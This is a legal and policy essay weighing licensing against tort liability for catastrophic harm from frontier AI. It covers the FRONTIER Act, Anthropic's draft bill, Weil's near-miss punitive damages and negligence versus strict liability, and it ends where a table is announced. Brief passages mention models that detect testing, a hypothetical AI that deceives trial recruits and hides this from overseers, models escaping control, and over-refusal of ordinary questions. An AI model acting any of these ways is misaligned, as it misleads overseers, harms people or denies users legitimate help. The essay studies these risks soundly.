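Regulators of other dangerous industries sometimes set limits in advance on how much risk they will accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers the risk of an industrial accident that would kill 50 or more people intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If a $1 trillion attack is at least as bad, the release fails this standard even with the precaution, which lowers the chance only to 1 in 2,000. The precaution can still be worth buying even though the release remains too dangerous to allow. Saeri and colleagues make a similar comparison for their survey results, arguing that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

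In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered limits on the risk from AI models, called risk thresholds. Under one such limit, for example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a fixed number of percentage points. They thought this approach was more principled than the alternatives, but that the risk was too hard to measure reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the latter. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Testers can check this more directly than they can measure risk.

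Developers' published policies are mostly based on model capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, which the company was still using to classify models in 2026. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework gives no figure for the acceptable probability of such harm.

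xAI's August 2025 framework did include a number. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries before the company would deploy it. This is easy to test, but it measures how often the model gives a forbidden answer, not how likely a catastrophe is. An attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the question and try again.

Even with a good estimate for each model, someone would have to decide whether the limit should apply to each model or to all of them combined. If 100 models each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% a year. No single company can control that total, which is a reason for a public body to set the limit. Koessler and her co-authors also thought regulators should ultimately set it. A company that chooses its own threshold and judges its own test results doesn't have to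 explain to anyone else why it accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance.

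## Licensing before release or judgment after harm

A regulator could require the company in the release case to defend that 1 in 1,000 chance before granting it a licence to release the model. A court could demand the same explanation after an attack, when the victims sue. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of when each approach works better.

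### Shavell's four factors

Shavell reasoned about outcomes. He wanted to know which system leaves society best off after subtracting the costs of accidents, precautions and administration. He thought the answer depended on four factors:

- If the people who create a risk know more about it than a regulator does, liability works better, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- If they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, liability gives them too little reason to prevent it, so regulation works better.
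- Regulation also works better if they would probably escape a lawsuit, for example because the harm takes years to appear or has many possible causes.
- Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts get involved only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check careful and careless people alike.

In the benefits case, no one has all the relevant knowledge. The applicant knows her own income, and the agency may learn that it misread a bank statement only when she objects. But she can't see that the same faulty rule has affected thousands of other people, which a tester could discover by running old files through the system. Governments can usually afford to compensate the people they wrong, as Australia eventually did after Robodebt. Lawsuits are unlikely, though, because many people never appeal, and in the United States sovereign immunity, the rule that people can't sue a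 government without its consent, often blocks claims for damages. A hearing costs money only when someone asks for one, but a single test protects every later applicant. Together, these factors suggest testing the system before the agency uses it and keeping hearings for the mistakes that tests miss.

In the release case, the company knows far more about its model than a regulator does. This favours liability, although an intelligence agency may know more about who is planning attacks, and nobody knows how likely an attack is. The other factors mostly favour regulation. The company can pay at most a tenth of the losses, so neither negligence nor strict liability could make it bear the full cost. Victims would certainly try to sue, but they might struggle to prove which model the attacker had used. A regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to check, so administrative costs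 would be low.

Shavell expected that the best policy would often combine regulation and liability. A regulator who knows little about each company can set a modest minimum standard, and the threat of liability can push companies to do more where they know it is worthwhile. That threat is weaker in the release case because the company could pay for only a small part of the harm.

His four factors also give no separate weight to whether victims get an answer or a remedy. A licence that prevented half of all attacks would do well on his test, but it would do nothing for the victims of the other half.

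### How a licence would work

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an early and influential case for regulating frontier models before release. The paper argues that waiting for harm is risky because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people have access to it, and models can spread quickly through theft or open publication.

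They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments know what companies are building, and some way to enforce the standards. The standards would include a risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, and monitoring afterwards. For enforcement they considered several options, of which a licence was the most demanding. They didn't design a complete licensing system, but one might work like this:

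1. A model needs a licence if its training uses more than a set amount of computing power. The company knows this figure before it starts, whereas it may not know what the model can do until training is finished.
2. The company and outside experts test whether the model could help with an attack and whether its safeguards hold up.
3. The agency grants the licence, refuses it, or grants it with conditions, such as paying for the $400 million precaution or restricting access to users whose identity the company has checked.
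4. If the agency refuses, it gives reasons, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to a court.
5. After release, the agency can suspend the licence if new evidence appears. Under existing American law, a federal agency must usually give a licence holder notice and a chance to comply first, but it can skip this step when public safety requires.

An agency might also require a licence before training, since thieves can steal an unreleased model and the company's own staff may be using it.

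A licence changes who has the burden of proof. In the release case, the company can't show that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, and the regulator can't show that it is 1 in 100. The model therefore stays off the market if the company has the burden of proof and is released if the regulator has it. For risks with no track record, who has the burden of proof could easily matter more than the official safety standard.

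### Objections to licensing

Safety tests are still unreliable, and some models can detect testing. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches half of these but also fails 5% of the safe ones. It would block 10 dangerous models and 49 safe ones. About 1% of the models that pass would be dangerous, compared with 2% before testing. That is a large benefit, but about five in six refusals would be mistakes. The developers of the 49 safe models need an appeal that includes a new test by someone else, because a judge who only checks the paperwork won't find the error.

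Regulatory capture is another worry, because regulators can come to depend on the companies they oversee for expertise, information and future jobs. Private checkers also have a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they put together, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. Rules on conflicts of interest help, but they can't create independent expertise when little exists outside the industry.

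Licences can also protect large companies from competition. If getting one costs $20 million, that is 0.4% of revenue for a developer earning $5 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million. The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, does this in tiers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. But officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If training became more efficient, a small company might build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations and fall outside the law altogether.

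In the United States, free speech law may be the most serious obstacle to licensing before release. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, government orders that stop speech before anyone hears it, and some have treated computer code as speech. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption code online, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first, so the question remained open.

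A regulator could reply that it wants to control what a product does, not what anyone says. This argument is fairly convincing for a service that runs on the company's own computers. It is less convincing when a company publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download, because that looks much more like Bernstein posting his code.

Even if releasing a model counts as speech, courts might still uphold some licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the U.S. Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was not protected speech. Any restraint before the judge ruled had to be brief. It therefore matters which side has to go to court and how soon, and current American proposals differ most on these points.

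### Licensing the checkers

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to check their safety practices. Individual models would not need a licence. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any problems, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether that was enough.

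Under the bill, verifiers must judge whether safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This writes the outcome-centred framing into law, and it produces an odd result in the release case. The expected loss without the precaution is $1 billion a year, so a model that brings $5 billion a year in benefits passes without it, even though the precaution is worth more than it costs. Because the test compares total benefits with total risk, it doesn't measure whether one more safeguard would be worthwhile or account for who gets the benefits and who bears the risk.

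The developer could face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file its response. But the bill lists no fine for a developer that responds on time and says it will ignore the verifier's advice. The department's rules might fill this gap, since they have to cover when corrective action is mandatory.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, praised the bill for letting competing verifiers improve their methods and letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. But it also wanted officials to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary on the bill, similarly objects that the government would see much but could act only on large events.

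Several provisions are meant to prevent capture. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether they still are. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem.

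However, the bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The hospital that lost its patient records in the release case couldn't sue a verifier, even one that had lied. Some protection may be necessary, since few organisations would agree to check a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But this protection removes one of verifiers' main reasons to be careful and leaves the threat of losing their licence as the main deterrent.

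### Emergency orders and the right to a hearing

The *FRONTIER Act* would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk, both foreseeable and material, of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. It isn't clear whether the release case qualifies. A government lawyer could argue that the risk is present even if the attack is probably years away. The company's lawyer would argue that a 1 in 1,000 chance is too small to be "material", a term for which the bill gives no numerical threshold.

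Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on a company on 1 March. Before doing so, he must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but he can skip this if the danger is too imminent to wait and he explains why in writing. The company has until 11 March to request a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, so if the company asks on the last day, he could take until 10 April. He must show the company all the information he relied on, and he has the burden of proving that adequate evidence supports the order.

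The provisional order would expire on 15 April at the latest. To keep the model off the market, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings before then. The company could bring an ordinary challenge in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., only once the final order was issued. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts.

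The company could therefore spend about six weeks under an order before a judge reviewed the evidence. American law has long allowed officials to act first in emergencies. In 1908 the U.S. Supreme Court let Chicago seize, without a prior hearing, poultry that inspectors believed was rotten, because people might eat it before a hearing and the owner could sue afterwards. But inspectors can examine poultry much more reliably than anyone can examine a frontier model. A hearing officer chosen by the secretary may also hesitate to tell him he was wrong.

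The judge could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, judges mostly ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, rather than deciding the question afresh. If she treated the release as protected speech, she might also object that *Freedman* requires the government to go to court, whereas under the bill the company has to. The bill does let companies challenge the emergency power itself as unconstitutional at any time.

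These protections all belong to the developer. Under the bill, a vaccine researcher who lost access because of an order would have no right to a hearing, and neither would people exposed to an attack if the secretary decided not to act. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but he doesn't have to issue an order. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have usually refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The secretary would have to send Congress every order he issued and a report twice a year, but the report wouldn't have to cover warnings he had declined to act on. He would therefore be far less accountable for failing to stop a model than for stopping one. Livermore's view is that governments contribute to catastrophic risk mainly by failing to act, which suggests that the lack of accountability for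 inaction is the more dangerous omission.

### Making the government ask a judge first

The AI company Anthropic has proposed a different order of events. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described a draft under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model. The draft uses the same thresholds for casualties and damage as the FRONTIER Act, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result.

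A judge with no stake in the decision would hear the case before the model was stopped, which is much closer to what *Goldberg* required for welfare payments and *Freedman* for films. At a steady risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, waiting two weeks for a ruling adds about $38 million in expected losses, which may be acceptable in exchange for an independent decision. But if officials had evidence of a 10% chance of an attack that week, the expected loss would be $100 billion. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay need not be long. The harder problem is that the judge would have to understand secret technical evidence very quickly, possibly without hearing from the other side.

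Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported. Anthropic would be one of the companies subject to the draft, and the government has already restricted its models without such a law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to keep all foreign nationals from using two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*.

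Both proposals would limit this kind of improvised action. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, could argue that the procedure didn't apply.

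Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were debating a third arrangement, in which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The phrase "reasonable steps" comes from negligence law, so an official would be judging before any harm what a court normally judges afterwards. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) adds that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

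### State laws and voluntary audits

States have moved faster than Congress. California has enacted SB 813, which concerns independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which concerns AI auditors. As in the FRONTIER Act, much of the government's oversight is directed at the verifiers and auditors. A verifier about to lose its approval would have a strong claim to a hearing, because American courts generally require one before a state revokes a licence that someone needs for work. Members of the public have no comparable claim to a hearing when a state approves a poor verifier.

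Illinois requires audits of frontier developers under SB 315. An audit doesn't stop a release by itself. In Bovens's terms, an auditor can ask questions and pass judgement, but someone else usually has to impose the consequences.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor's findings might be embarrassed but would not have broken the law.

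Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations had told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. The signatories included Consumer Reports and Common Cause, which mostly work on consumer protection and accountable government, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which worry about catastrophe.

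### What experts expected and what has passed

Support for mandatory audits was much weaker among experts consulted by RAND, an American research organisation. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 specialists in AI technology and policy over three rounds in January and February 2025. The panel rated 11 categories of measures that might give developers reasons to lower the chance of a catastrophe. It considered incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising.

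This is weaker evidence against audits than it seems. The experts judged feasibility as well as desirability, so a measure that would work well could still score badly if they thought Congress was unlikely to pass it. They became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. The panel was also small and based entirely in the United States, and it answered more than a year before the summer 2026 incidents cited in the letter to the Senate.

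Since then, California has passed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, along with SB 813 and AB 1405. New York has passed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed SB 315. Romanosky and colleagues had suggested that progress might depend on the states, and their panel thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years. Both judgements have held up so far. But Illinois has shown that a mandatory audit law can pass, even if its effect on risk is still unknown.

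None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. Then the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again.

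Trahan's rewrite matters most for the state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the version she outlined on 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, although she had not released the full text. This change would leave technology companies without the single national rule they want.

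Anthropic's bill was still an early, private draft when Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described it on 5 November. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Other proposals differ more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, by which time some people would already have been harmed.

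Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Lau and colleagues give totals of 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On those numbers, an override would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted and every Democrat supported it.

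## How liability rules deter catastrophic harm, and where they fail

The company in the release case could be sued even if Congress never passes any of these bills. Tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that this duty covers AI developers. It is less clear that the threat of a lawsuit would persuade the company to pay for its $400 million precaution.

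### What a victim has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the hospital that lost its patient records has to prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damages.

The duty is uncertain because a criminal carried out the attack. Courts now tend to excuse a defendant for someone else's crime only if it was unforeseeable, and AI companies have warned about cyberattacks so often that they would struggle to argue that this one was. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought liability would harm society. States could similarly differ over the liability of AI companies.

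A court can decide whether there was a breach by comparing the burden of a precaution with the expected loss from omitting it. Judge Learned Hand did this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. He reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Under this test, known as the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

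In the release case, P is how much the precaution lowers the chance of an attack. The formula therefore gives the same answer as the expected-loss calculation. Refusing the precaution is negligent if the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, but reasonable if it is 1 in 100,000.

Few jurors will do this calculation. Under California's standard instructions, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, without a formula. They will also know that the attack happened, and people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it. A company that honestly and carefully put the chance at 1 in 100,000 might still lose.

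Causation may be the hardest element to prove. The hospital has to show that the precaution would probably have stopped this attack and which model the attacker used. If he ran a downloaded copy on his own computer, the company has no logs of what he did.

Even victims who can prove all this may not recover everything they lost. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the income a shop loses when its customers can't pay by card for a week. Judges also sometimes limit liability because it would otherwise be enormous.

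### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove breach. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger has to pay for the harm that results, however careful they were. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how great the danger is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is.

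The hospital would gain a great deal from strict liability, because it would only need to link the attack to the model and prove its losses. It wouldn't have to prove that the company should have bought the precaution, or that the precaution would have stopped the attack.

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous because he expects them to ask overly narrow questions under negligence law. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he needed such a heavy car. Weil thinks courts will ask whether an AI company followed standard safety practices, not whether it should have released the model at all. If nobody yet knows how to make a model safe, a company could follow every standard practice and still impose a huge risk.

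Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence can cover the decision to release an AI model. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket is too dangerous to play on a ground, "it should not be played there at all". Ramakrishnan accepts that social norms lead courts to ignore a driver's choice of route, but he sees no comparable norm that allows companies to release dangerous models because the danger was hard to prevent.

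Ramakrishnan seems right about what courts can do, though Weil may still be right about how they will usually rule. Judges would also have to stretch existing law to adopt Weil's rule. They have mostly refused to hold people strictly liable for selling dangerous things, as opposed to using them. The latest edition of the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American tort law, excludes activities in common use from strict liability, so the case for applying it could weaken as more companies build dangerous models. A legislature could avoid both problems by passing a statute.

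A third possibility is products liability, which applies to the makers and sellers of defective goods. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, an unsafe design, or inadequate warnings. For designs, many courts ask whether a safer alternative was available at a reasonable cost, even though this liability is often called strict. In the release case the alternative is a model with the $400 million precaution, so the court is in effect applying the Hand formula again.

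It isn't settled whether an AI model is a product. Even if it is, products liability wouldn't easily cover a stolen model or one that its developer used only internally, because nobody sold it. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, identifies another problem, a "perfection tax" on safety measures. Under one legal test, a product is defective if it fails to do what its maker clearly intended. A developer who adds a filter intends it to block all harmful content, so every failure counts as a malfunction, even if the filter prevents most harm and nobody could have built a better one.

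Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different kinds of AI harm need different rules. This is sensible for a technology that can both misdiagnose a patient and help a criminal, but even a rule suited to the catastrophe in the release case would face the problem that the company cannot pay.

### When the company can't pay

If the company had $1 trillion, both negligence and strict liability would give it a reason to take the precaution. Under strict liability, the precaution would cut its expected damages from $1 billion a year to $500 million, which is worth $400 million. Under negligence, taking the precaution would count as acting reasonably, so the company would owe nothing and save the full $1 billion.

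But the company can pay at most $100 billion. Under strict liability, its expected damages are $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. The precaution saves society $500 million a year in expected losses but saves the company only $50 million, so a company that cares only about money won't spend $400 million on it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $800 billion to lose.

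Negligence does slightly better here. If the precaution clears the company of all liability, it saves the company $100 million instead of $50 million. A precaution costing $75 million would then be worth buying under negligence but not under strict liability. The $400 million precaution isn't worth buying under either rule.

Mandatory insurance can fix this only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. Suppose the law required the company to insure against the whole $1 trillion loss. If the insurer charged only the expected loss, the premium would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. The company would then spend $400 million on the precaution to save $500 million in premiums. But an insurer that can't tell has to charge the same premium either way.

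But no insurer could sell this policy. The broker Aon estimated the capital of the entire global reinsurance industry, which insures insurers, at about $715 billion at the end of 2024, and that money already backs policies on hurricanes and other risks. Adding $300 billion of insurance to the company's own $100 billion would raise the value of the precaution to the company and its insurer to only $200 million a year, half the precaution's cost.

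The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance and then share the cost of a large accident, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Operators don't have to pay for losses beyond that. Weil thinks such a cap makes sense if the main purpose of liability is to compensate people, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes, because operators have no financial reason to worry about losses above the cap.

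Compulsory insurance would also give insurers a power much like a regulator's, because a company couldn't release a model that none of them would cover. A private insurer could decline without giving reasons or allowing an appeal, which a regulator refusing a licence would usually have to do. Someone would have to set the required amount of insurance by estimating the worst harm a model is likely to cause. Weil acknowledges that this would probably need better methods for testing models.

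### Charging for near misses

Weil's main solution to the judgment-proof problem is to collect punitive damages before a catastrophe happens. Punitive damages exceed what is needed to compensate the victim, and courts normally reserve them for outrageous or reckless conduct. Weil would also award them when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been an uninsurable disaster.

In one of Weil's examples, a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can afford to compensate them. But the incident also shows that the system deceives people to achieve its goals, and a more capable system might have hidden this until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the responsible company pay for that larger risk too.

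In the release case, the company can cover only $100 billion of the $1 trillion loss. At a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack, the other $900 billion amounts to $900 million a year in expected losses that the company would not pay. If the model also has a 10% chance each year of contributing to a smaller, related attack, such as one on a single hospital, a court could add $9 billion to the damages for each smaller attack. The company would then expect to pay an extra $900 million a year, which matches the uncovered loss.

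The company's expected damages from the large attack and the added awards now total $1 billion a year, the same as the expected harm to society. If the precaution halves the chance of the smaller attacks as well as the large one, it saves the company $500 million a year, which gives the company a reason to buy it.

This result depends on the assumption that the precaution also halves the smaller attacks. If it stopped only large attacks and courts kept adding $9 billion for each small one, the company would again save just $50 million. A court could fix this by adding only $4.5 billion when a company had taken the precaution, but it would need to know how much the precaution had reduced the larger risk.

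Weil's method also requires enough near misses. He calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only 10, they probably couldn't deal with the most extreme risks. In the release case, there are 100 smaller attacks for every large one. If there were fewer than nine, the extra award would exceed $100 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. Weil says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

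A court would also have to estimate the chance of the large attack, which nobody knows. The extra award would be $90 billion if the chance were 1 in 100, but $90 million if it were 1 in 100,000. Two juries hearing about similar incidents could each rely on a respectable expert and reach figures a thousand times apart.

The U.S. Supreme Court might not allow such awards anyway. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. If the smaller attack cost a hospital $50 million, an extra $9 billion would be 180 times its loss. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it also ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case, and most people exposed to the large attack would not be parties. A statute couldn't simply override these decisions, because they interpret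 the Constitution.

It may also seem unfair for one hospital to collect $9 billion for a risk to everybody. A legislature could send most of the money to a public fund, as some states already do with part of punitive awards. The proposal would do a lot for accountability, because the company would have to justify the risk to a court while the people exposed to it are still unharmed.

In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that it preferred making companies liable for actual catastrophes to enforcing rules before any harm occurred. Weil replied that nobody could sue after human extinction, and that a smaller disaster might still bankrupt the company or disrupt society so badly that courts stop working.

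### A bill for state legislatures

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a draft law for states to adopt. It would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It covers general-purpose models that could cause such harm, from developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run.

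A harm is catastrophic under the bill if it involves any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

A company couldn't defend itself by saying that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them, and that developer could then seek a share from the others. This would help victims when one contributor was bankrupt. Developers who publish a model's parameters would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of publication, even if someone else had modified the model.

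The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short case for the bill, argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold all the evidence about design and safety choices. The release case supports this argument. The hospital in the $1 trillion attack could win without proving that the precaution would have saved it.

However, the bill doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. It neither requires insurance nor provides for punitive damages. The company would still have only $100 billion, and the precaution would still save it only $50 million a year. The bill would do more to prevent medium-sized catastrophes, such as a $20 billion attack, since the company could pay for those in full.

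The bill also leaves out most near misses. An attack that cost one hospital $50 million, hurt nobody and didn't significantly disrupt infrastructure would fall below every threshold. Victims of smaller attacks would have to rely on existing law, which the bill preserves. Weil's proposal, by contrast, would use these cases to make companies pay for larger risks.

### Federal rules and private contracts

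Some critics think even existing state liability law goes too far. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on many state AI rules, which the Senate rejected in July 2025. According to Weil's summary in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Frazier thinks that differing state rules would burden small developers in particular, that norms about AI are too unsettled for courts to rely on, and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently.

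Weil replies that these are reasons to prefer liability. Legislators who disagree about the danger can't agree on a safety standard, but a court can still order a company to pay for an injury that has happened. Strict liability also gives companies little to comply with, so it can't create 50 conflicting sets of requirements. He adds that customers can switch to a safer company, but strangers who are harmed have no such influence.

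Weil is more convincing about compensation than about punitive damages. To work out the $9 billion in punitive damages, a judge would need a view on the chance of a global catastrophe, which she doesn't need when valuing a hospital's lost records. States could also differ on whether liability is strict, which harms it covers and how much a company owes. Weil accepts that there is a case for a federal liability rule, but he objects to blocking state rules when Congress has nothing to replace them with.

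Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, has argued for relying more on contracts. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he explains that contracts once decided most questions of liability, while tort law filled the gaps. This began to break down as large corporations, mass-produced goods and more dangerous technology emerged.

Contracts let people who buy AI settle liability in advance. A hospital that wants a model to read X-rays can agree with the seller on who pays for a missed tumour, and can pay more for a better guarantee. Both sides then know their exposure without waiting years for a court to define reasonable care. But the hospital in the release case never bought anything from the company, so it couldn't negotiate. In the benefits case, the agency could make its vendor pay for scoring errors, but the applicant wouldn't be a party to that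 contract.

Stronger companies can also use contracts to push risk onto weaker ones. The Future of Life Institute complains that frontier developers do this to small businesses that can't test or fix the underlying model. Its bill would therefore void any contract term that makes another business cover a developer's liability under the bill.

### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because companies receive only part of the benefit their models produce. Suppose the model in the release case is worth $5 billion a year to society but earns its developer only $800 million. If damages covered the whole risk, strict liability would cost the developer $900 million a year, with $400 million going to the precaution and $500 million to expected damages. The developer would withhold the model, even though it does society far more good than harm. Under a negligence rule,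 the developer would pay for the precaution, owe no damages and keep $400 million.

Strict liability could also make models less useful. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about drug doses would train its model to refuse almost every question about them, including a worried parent's. Weil proposes subsidies for beneficial AI to correct for this. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the incentive to refuse that question, and that no government is likely to manage a subsidy detailed enough to change it.

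He does want to make negligence easier to prove. If a model does something that would be a crime for a person, such as stealing money, he would let a jury infer from that alone that its developer was careless. This would help people injured by a malfunctioning model. It would do little for the hospital in the release case, because the model did what the attacker asked.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives a company that might go bankrupt better incentives than strict liability does. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns follow from his figures.

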